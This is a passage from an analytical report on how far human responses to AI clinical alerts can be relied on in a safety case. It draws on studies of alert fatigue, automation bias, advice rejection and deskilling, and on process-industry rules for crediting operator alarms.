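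Other hospitals' records give desensitisation a little more support. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts prompting doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. Doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) covers 2.7 million drug alerts from a Seoul hospital's first 18 months with a new system. After about a year, doctors began to disregard a growing share of the alerts. But the number of alerts was also growing, and the change was largest among the doctors who received the most, so overload could also explain it.

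*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a system built on several language models that advises emergency doctors. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%, or by nearly three quarters over four hours. Yearly totals of patients and visits cannot show this kind of decline within a shift. Use also fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, so bad advice is an unlikely cause.

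Doctors had to open SHAKED themselves, however, so the trial measured their willingness to seek advice, which may fall faster than their response to an alert that appears automatically. The result is still a reason for a hospital to measure *r* late in the shift as well as early, because an average over the whole day could hide a period in which few alerts lead to action.

### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

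Hospitals usually measure alert fatigue by the override rate, which is the share of alerts that clinicians do not follow. Ancker and colleagues cite earlier research that found override rates of 49% to 96%, and the clinicians in their own study accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles on systems that warn doctors about drug allergies. In one of the largest studies, doctors overrode 81% of 158,023 allergy alerts. In another, the override rate at two academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

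Many of these overrides are correct. Doctors who override an allergy alert often explain that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, or that the benefit outweighs the risk. Légat and colleagues found only one study of what happened to patients afterwards, and in that study overridden allergy alerts rarely led to harm. On the example ward, a nurse who judged every alert perfectly would dismiss 86% of the alerts at setting A and 62% at setting B.

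A lower override rate can even be a bad sign. Suppose one group of nurses at setting A dismisses 90% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones. Their override rate is 79%, and they dismiss 16 correct alerts. A second group dismisses 60% of all alerts at random. Their override rate is lower, but they dismiss 96 correct alerts.

A safety case therefore needs separate response rates for correct and false alerts. A hospital could estimate them by asking clinicians to judge which alerts in a sample deserved action, without telling them how staff responded. The review is slow, and reviewers will sometimes disagree, but an override rate from the system's log cannot replace it.

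Without such a review, the evidence that doctors use judgement is only indirect. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examined 102,887 drug alerts in the emergency department of the same Seoul hospital. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. They apparently took more care when a mistake could do more harm, although the figures do not show how many overrides were right.

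### What false alarms do to compliance and reliance

Researchers can isolate learned distrust in experiments because they control how often the alarm is wrong. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance with alerts, and misses should reduce only reliance on the system's silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures.

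One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials that had no failure. The fourth group's alarm caught only 8 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from non-failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
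| Seconds to report a failure when the alarm was correct | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system did worse than students with no alarm at all. The false alarms slowed their responses more than they reduced compliance. These students still agreed with 93% of the system's correct alarms, but they took about four times as long to respond as the group with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. Checking a gauge on the same screen takes a second or two, whereas a nurse may have to walk to another room to check an alarm.

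False alarms also reduced reliance. Before any alarm sounded, the third group made much larger tracking errors than the group with the perfect alarm. They seem to have kept looking at the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a failure and they could have trusted its silence. Misses did not affect compliance, since students whose alarm missed most failures responded to it as quickly as those with the perfect one.

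The false-alarm-prone system was unusually poor, which limits how far the experiment's results apply to a hospital alert. It sounded in 80% of the trials without a failure, so an alarm multiplied the odds of a failure by only 1.25, compared with 8 at setting A. Still, 56% of its alarms were correct, because half of all trials contained a failure. On the ward, setting A's alerts are far more informative, but only 14% of them are correct. If people judge an alert mainly by how often it is right, they may distrust a good detector of a rare event more than a bad detector of a common one.

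A less extreme experiment found a similar asymmetry. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to search blurred grids of digits for the number 3. Before each grid, students saw either a red cue indicating that the 3 was present or a green cue indicating that it was absent. When a quarter of the red cues were false, students gave no weight to the green cue, although it was right 90% of the time. When only 5% of the red cues were false, they relied on the green one. Making the green cue less accurate had no detectable effect on how they responded to the red one. In every group, students would have done better by simply following the cues.

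Lower reliance can also help a safety case. A nurse who trusts the absence of an alert less watches patients more closely and may catch more of those the AI misses, which raises *q*. But the tracking errors suggest that this extra attention is taken from other tasks, and on a ward it may come from other patients.

People still respond somewhat to bad warnings. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) describes a simulated production task in which students only partly adjusted to how accurate a warning was and kept responding to worthless warnings throughout. These were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging.

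Ancker and colleagues mention that the adjustment might work by probability matching, in which people act on an alert about as often as such alerts turn out to be correct. On the example ward, staff would then act on 14% of the alerts at setting A and 38% at setting B. By all three routes combined, they would catch about 77 patients at setting A and 104 at setting B, both fewer than the 120 they caught without the AI. Real nurses should do better because they can examine the patient and act more often on correct alerts than on false ones. How much better they do depends on how easily they can check an alert.

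### Tornado warnings

Evidence from the public is more mixed. In the early 2010s, about three quarters of US tornado warnings were false alarms. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio, which equals one minus the positive predictive value and differs from the false-alarm rate defined earlier.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested whether differences in the false-alarm ratio across the United States affected deaths and injuries. It found strong statistical evidence that they did, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that a tornado is more likely to kill people in an area with a higher-than-average false-alarm rate.

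*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether residents of the southeastern US took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the ratio were also unrelated to the real figure, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

The two findings are hard to reconcile if distrust explains the higher casualties, because people cannot lose trust over a false-alarm ratio they have not noticed. Casualties might be higher in places with many false alarms for another reason, such as that storms that are hard to forecast may also be hard to escape. On the other hand, people may not act as they report when a tornado approaches, and deaths measure harm more directly.

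Forecasters have nevertheless moved towards fewer warnings. The National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011* describes how, after that month's tornadoes, the agency's office in Birmingham, Alabama, worked with social scientists on getting people to heed warnings. The Christian Science Monitor reports that forecasters nationally raised their threshold for issuing warnings without becoming more skilled, so they miss more tornadoes and give shorter notice. If the public barely notices false alarms, accepting these drawbacks to reduce them gains little. The case for fewer alerts is stronger on a hospital ward, where the same nurses receive many alerts and usually soon learn whether each one was right.

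### Fewer alerts and new misses

Removing some alerts may restore people's response to the rest, but someone has to choose which ones to remove. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 crashed into a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 people. Air traffic controllers on the island had a system designed to warn them when an aircraft was dangerously low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had turned off its warnings for almost all of the area around the airport to reduce nuisance alarms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, mainly blamed the crew's handling of the approach but listed the disabled warnings as a contributing factor. It calculated that, had the warnings been on, the system would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact.

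The inhibition depended on an aircraft's location, so it silenced useful alarms as well as useless ones. A better filter would mostly remove alerts that staff would be right to dismiss. Légat and colleagues suggest regularly reviewing the rules that trigger allergy alerts, and they describe a hospital system whose managers reduced the number of alerts by removing those caused by inactive ingredients.

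A fall in the override rate can overstate how much pruning improves the response. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after managers retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this far without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. They originally accepted 7 of every 100 alerts. If managers removed 50 that the pharmacists always overrode, they would still accept 7 of the remaining 50, which is an override rate of 86%. Pruning would still have saved them time, but to show that it restored their attention, the hospital would need to find that they accepted more of the remaining alerts.

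Suppressing repeated alerts has some of the best support, at least for drug alerts. Once the New York clinicians had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the later copies, so suppressing a thousand copies would lose about one acceptance. But after overriding a reminder, they still accepted about 12% of the repeats, some of which may have arrived at a better moment. It is harder to decide when to suppress repeated alerts about a deteriorating patient, because a second alert may mean that the patient has become worse since the nurse dismissed the first. It would be safer to suppress a repeat only if the patient's risk score has not risen by more than a set amount.

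Limiting the number of alerts per shift would directly reduce overload. In a trial of public health messages that Ancker and colleagues cite, each additional message per week reduced the odds that recipients remembered a message's content by 41%. But a fixed limit fails when many patients deteriorate together, as in a flu outbreak, much as one fault in an industrial plant can set off many alarms. The tenth-sickest patient on such a day may be in more danger than the sickest patient on a quiet day. Raising the threshold for alerts also reduces their number, but still allows more alerts when more patients are in danger.

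Sorting alerts by urgency avoids some of this loss by making the weaker alerts less intrusive instead of dropping them. The example ward could interrupt nurses only for the 316 alerts at setting B and put the other 824 from setting A on a list. Only 40 of the listed alerts, or about 5%, would be correct, so nurses might soon stop reading the list. They might also assume that a patient on the list can wait. Google's quiet earthquake alerts in Turkey had a similar weakness.

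The Seoul hospital chose a passive display for all its drug alerts. A message appears below the prescription while the doctor types, and the doctor can carry on without clicking anything. Across the hospital, doctors overrode 62% of alerts, towards the lower end of the published range. The comparison is weak because hospitals show different alerts and define overrides differently. Cha and colleagues also found that the rate rose after the first year. A near-hard-stop alert, which a doctor cannot easily get past, is harder to overlook but can delay treatment that a patient needs.

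Some hospitals instead have remote nurses screen the alerts before they reach the ward, which spares the ward staff but exposes the screeners to all the false alarms. With a passive display, it can be hard to show in a safety case whether doctors saw the alerts. The Seoul system's log records only whether the doctor changed the prescription, so an alert the doctor considered and rejected looks the same as one the doctor never saw.

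## How advice changes human judgement

A nurse who notices an alert and has time to consider it still has to decide whether it is right, and the alert itself can influence that decision. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves. It leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, as when a doctor gives antibiotics to a patient without an infection because an alert suggested sepsis. It also leads to omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice.

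In the formula for *D*, rejecting correct alerts lowers *r*, and omission errors lower *q*. Commission errors make each false alarm more harmful, so they belong in *c* and don't appear in *D*.

### Why the error rates cannot be multiplied

At setting A, the ward AI misses 20% of deteriorating patients, and staff working without it miss 40%. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if staff using the AI still miss 40% of the patients it misses. On that assumption, 8% of deteriorating patients would be missed by both, and the ward would catch 184 of 200 at setting A and 168 at setting B.

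This assumes that staff act on every correct alert (*r* = 1), and that they catch the patients the AI misses as often as they catch patients in general (*q* = *h*). The second assumption can fail even if staff never see the AI's output, because a case that is hard for the software is often hard for people too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) ran a diagnostic assistant in the background of consultations where doctors could not see it. In 19 of the 47 cases where the assistant's diagnosis was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis was the same.

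Seeing an AI's output makes people's errors overlap further with the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The cases were the same, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also spent less time looking at the cancers when the AI had not flagged them.

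If an AI misses 10% of cancers, these figures imply that the AI and a reader working without it would both miss 2.9% of all cancers, but the AI and a reader who had seen its output would both miss 6.1%. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, so the exact ratio may not hold in routine screening. A safety case still needs a measurement of how often people using the AI miss what the AI misses.

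### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of commission errors. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

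| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop in accuracy is a poor guide to clinical practice. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, so the drop combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than with systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

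Other studies fill some of these gaps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted its wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

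More recent experiments use language models, whose advice comes in fluent prose. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and all could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

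Physicians with unchanged advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The second group's score includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the others, even though only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much good advice helps.

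In a simulation by Cusacovich and his co-authors, 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could give up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

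| | Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's when visible | Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 82% (73 of 89) | 64% (47 of 73) |
| AI was wrong | 57% (29 of 51) | 40% (19 of 47) |

Showing doctors the AI's advice increased their agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 16 points when it was wrong. The doctors apparently had little ability to tell right advice from wrong, and benefited mainly because the AI was right more often than not. However, the increase for wrong advice was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 37 points. The study lists the company that makes the assistant among its affiliations.

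Doctors would probably have made most of the 29 matching errors without seeing the advice. The hidden-advice column is a useful control because, without it, a reader might attribute all 29 to automation bias.

A more accurate AI may not solve the problem, because people may check it less. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI assessed CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and its users follow 30% of its errors, so they make three commission errors per 100 cases. If an upgrade halves the AI's error rate but users then follow 80% of its errors, they will make four per 100.

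### When police treat a lead as an identification

Police forces that use face recognition often tell officers to treat a match only as a lead, so the software's official role is advisory. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, after software matched a blurry image from the shop's security camera to his old driving-licence photo. The state police had described the match in their report as an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

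A detective had sought confirmation by showing six photos to a security contractor, who picked Williams. But the contractor had seen the theft only in the camera footage. Police held Williams for about 30 hours for a crime he did not commit.

Even an eyewitness may not be an independent check on a face-recognition match. The software searches a large database for the faces most like the culprit's, so when it is wrong, it tends to pick someone who looks similar. A witness who sees that person's photo is likely to make the same mistake. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. The victim had picked out her photo after a face-recognition search produced her name.

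In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, and not to put someone in a photo line-up when only a match connects them to the crime. Phone location records or an alibi would be a better check than a line-up, because their errors don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

These cases became public because the arrests were wrong, so they are not a measure of how often officers follow a false match. But they show that attaching a written warning to advice is weak evidence that people will treat it only as advice.

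### Rejecting correct advice

In other experiments, people lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the doctors with access had a median score of 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The trial did not establish why doctors with access scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

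*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, on complex cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. The trial recorded what happened to each answer. The AI group's final top three diagnoses included the correct one 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

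Participants first gave a wrong answer in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right. They corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. They first gave a correct answer in 69 cases, and switched to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion in only one. These 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the participant, so wrong advice may have misled participants more often than one time in 69. Even so, rejecting good advice was clearly a larger problem in this trial than accepting bad advice.

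*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The pair outperformed both when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

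In one experiment, people classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate, and the pair reached 90%. When people in the same experiment looked for fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

The overall loss is less certain than the average suggests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, did not show it. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone,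 so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only a small part of their work.

Both reviews found that results varied widely between experiments, so neither average can replace a measurement on a particular ward. They also use two different baselines. The relevant baseline for a safety case is people without AI, and people with AI do better on average. When people with AI do worse than the AI alone, that is a missed opportunity and perhaps a reason to divide the work differently, but it does not mean that the advice made anyone less safe.

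### Loss of skill

Relying on an AI could also make people worse at doing the task without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, which had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies they performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Fortune (2025) reports that one of the researchers, Marcin Romańczyk, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance on AI.

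The fall remained after statistical adjustment for other factors, but the study was not randomised. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods in ways the adjustment missed, or detection may have varied with the season. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. But an editorial in an endoscopy journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy as a reassuring signal.

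If the effect is real, it creates two problems for a safety case. First, staff would perform worse during an outage than they did before the hospital bought the AI. On the example ward, a proportional fall would reduce *h* from 0.6 to about 0.47, so staff would catch about 95 of the 200 patients instead of 120. Second, a hospital that estimates *h* by switching off an established AI may overstate the AI's benefit, because it is comparing the AI with staff whose skills have declined. It is better to measure *h* before installation.

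### The ward example with less vigilant staff

Suppose, as before, that staff act on 50% of correct alerts at setting A and 80% at setting B. Suppose also that they now watch patients less closely themselves, and catch only 40% of those for whom the AI raises no alert. The result depends heavily on what happens to patients whose alerts staff dismissed.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught because of an alert | 80 | 96 |
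| Caught with no alert | 16 | 32 |
| Total if staff catch none of the dismissed patients | 96 | 128 |
| Total if staff catch 40% of the dismissed patients | 128 | about 138 |
| Total from multiplying the separate error rates | 184 | 168 |

Without the AI, staff caught 120 patients. Under setting A, they catch 24 fewer if a nurse who dismisses an alert regards the patient as checked and stops looking, but 8 more if staff keep watching dismissed patients as closely as the others. Setting B is an improvement in both cases. Multiplying the error rates overstates both totals and ranks the settings in the wrong order.

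A more sensitive AI would help little at setting A if staff still ignored the patients they had dismissed. Raising its sensitivity from 80% to 90% would increase the total only from 96 to 98, because staff would dismiss half of the new alerts too. Getting staff to catch 40% of dismissed patients would save another 32. A rule that someone looks again at every dismissed patient after an hour or two might therefore help more than better software, if the ward has the staff to follow it.

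### Testing the remedies

An explanation is supposed to help people tell good advice from bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to each diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

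| Format | AI's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points | Followed the AI when right | Followed the AI when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first item) | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did follow wrong advice less often than those who saw the ranked list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Their advantage over the diagnosis-only group seems to have come from following correct advice more often, and from the AI being right in one more case out of 20. They also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning behind it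 was wrong (94%) than when it was right (91%), which seems unlikely if they were checking the reasoning carefully. When the researchers considered only cases in which the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

The meta-analyses also disagree about explanations. The 2024 review found no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that AI improved people's performance more when it explained its advice. Both this and the radiology results would make sense if explanations mainly make people more willing to accept advice. That improves average performance when the AI is usually right, but does little to help people catch its errors. An alert that shows a nurse the blood pressure reading that triggered it may be more useful, because the nurse can take the reading again.

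Radiologists shown the ranked list did worst, following wrong advice at least twice as often as those in the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else. The figures for wrong advice are rough because they come from only four to seven cases per format.

Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own analysis first scored 75% before seeing any AI output and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, but clinicians who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The AI performed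 well on these cases, so the trial mostly measured how readily people accept good advice. Judging first should help most when the advice is wrong, which this trial could hardly test.

It can also go wrong in two other ways. In Everett's trial, when the AI received the clinician's answer before giving its own, it appears to have copied from it. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion is independent only if the software produces its answer before it receives the person's. In the kidney trial, participants who knew that advice was coming got 25.4% of their first answers right, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. The difference may be chance, or they may have made less effort. Nurses on a ward cannot judge every patient just before an alert, but they could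 record a concern level on their rounds before opening the AI's scores.

There is little evidence so far that displaying an AI's confidence helps. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), but the 2024 meta-analysis found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Showing a probability on each alert also cannot help patients for whom the AI raises no alert.

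Training may well help people to use good advice, but there is little evidence that it helps them to reject bad advice. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output and still followed planted errors, though the trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the damage. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another trial in which doctors who had also taken an AI-literacy course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it.

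Planted test cases can at least measure the problem. Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags to check whether screeners notice them. A hospital could likewise give staff stored cases with some wrong alerts and some missing ones, and count the commission and omission errors. A small test leaves the error rate uncertain. If a doctor rejects all 10 wrong alerts in a test, the doctor's true rate of following wrong advice could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Staff who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual.

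Hiding the test among real alerts would avoid that, but it would add to the false alarms nurses already receive, and the hospital would have to reveal each test alert before anyone treated a patient because of it. The hospital could not ethically withhold a correct alert about a deteriorating patient, so to measure omission errors it would have to use simulations or review real cases that the AI missed.

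## How much risk reduction a human response can be credited with

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many of their alarms prevent an accident only if an operator responds, so engineers have to decide how much protection the alarm and the operator provide together. Engineers have methods for expressing that protection as a number in a safety case, and rules that limit when they may claim it.

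### Layers of protection

A layer of protection is a safeguard that could stop an accident by itself. A fuel tank might have an alarm that prompts an operator to close a valve, and a separate switch that closes the valve automatically. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a layer fails when it is needed. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD, so a layer that fails once in 10 demands reduces the risk by a factor of 10.

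British regulators and industry described how to combine layers in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which they wrote after a tank overflow led to an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. In its simplest form, the calculation is

accident frequency = frequency of the initial fault × PFD<sub>1</sub> × PFD<sub>2</sub> × …

In the full version, the analyst adds up the results for every possible cause, includes the chance of circumstances that make the outcome worse, and then compares the total with a target.

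Suppose a fault starts to overfill the tank once every 10 years, the operator fails to respond to 1 alarm in 10, and the automatic switch fails 1 time in 100. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years. If the operator actually misses half the alarms, it overflows once in 2,000 years. Multiplying these rates is valid only if the layers fail independently.

### How much credit operators get

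Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considers an operator part of the safety system if the operator has to act. It says analysts typically assume that, in a well-designed system, the operator fails 1 in 10 times when action is needed. A rate of 1 in 100 may be achievable, but only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them.

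HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* divides the alarms that plants rely on to prevent major accidents into two classes, those that reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 and those that reduce it by more. In both classes, the alarm function includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses.

An alarm in the second class has to meet BS EN 61511, the standard for instrumented safety systems in the process industries. HSE also summarises rules for such alarms from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), an industry body. The alarm should be independent of the system that controls the process. It should look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay in view while it is active. The operator's response has to be written down, simple, obvious and always the same, and the company has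 to state and verify the operator workload and performance it assumes.

EEMUA defines the PFD of such an alarm as that of the whole function, including the operator, and requires it to be below 0.1. HSE's typical figure for operator failure is 10%, which already equals that limit. If the equipment also fails 2% of the time, the function fails about 12% of the time, giving a risk reduction factor of 8.5. An alarm can therefore reach the second class only if its operators fail less often than HSE's typical figure.

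The first class also has conditions. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) quotes advice accompanying the standard that companies should document the response to the alarm, show that there is time for it, and train the operator.

Companies have applied these ideas very differently. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners worldwide, found that some companies gave alarms no credit, while others allowed a factor of up to 100. Two companies could therefore calculate accident frequencies 100 times apart for the same tank and alarm. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (2026), by Bridges, Dowell and Massello, who work for a process-safety consultancy, allows a factor of exactly 10 if the company can demonstrate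 it and no credit otherwise.

### Conditions for credit

A human response earns credit only if it is independent of whatever caused the problem and of the other safeguards. Bridges and colleagues give no credit to an operator for correcting their own mistake, because the tiredness or distraction behind it is probably still there. In one of their examples, an operator is supposed to switch storage vessels when the level indicator shows one is running low. A low-level alarm from the same indicator earns no credit, because the indicator is part of the cause. A ward AI that depends on vital signs recorded by nurses has a similar weakness, because an overloaded nurse may skip the observations the AI needs and also be slow to answer its alerts.

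There also has to be enough time to respond. Bridges and colleagues add up the time to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it, and they usually want the total to be within half the time before harm becomes unavoidable. The operator also needs to have more than 5 minutes to respond from the control room, or more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. Suppose a ward patient needs treatment within two hours of an alert. If the nurse takes 20 minutes to see the alert, the doctor arrives 30 minutes later and the drug takes another 20 minutes to start, the total of 70 minutes is within two hours but over the 60-minute limit.

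People are also more likely to reach the right diagnosis when they have more time. Bridges and colleagues cite estimates that operators in nuclear control rooms have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with 10 minutes and a 99% chance with 40. They give no credit for a response that requires someone to diagnose a new kind of fault.

The action has to be clear in advance. Bridges and colleagues want a guide for each alarm that covers any immediate action, how to tell whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. "Review the patient" would probably be too vague. "Repeat the blood pressure, and call the doctor if it is still below 90" comes closer, but the right action is harder to specify for a patient than for an overfilling tank because a patient can deteriorate in more ways.

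Finally, the company has to train everyone who might respond, including those who cover for absences, and test whether they can do it. Bridges and colleagues say some organisations wrongly assume that having a procedure and a training programme entitles them to claim a PFD of 0.1.

Under their own method for estimating the PFD, a response can easily lose its credit. The method multiplies an error rate of 0.0008 by penalties for poor conditions and lack of practice. For someone who practises *n* times a year, the practice penalty is roughly (250/*n*)<sup>0.6</sup>. Practising once a year gives a penalty of about 27 and a PFD of about 0.02. A working day of 12 hours or more multiplies that PFD by 5, to 0.11, which is just over the limit. Practising four times a year would bring it back down to about 0.05. The penalties rest partly on judgement, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that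 a yearly drill is a weak basis for credit on a ward with 12-hour shifts.

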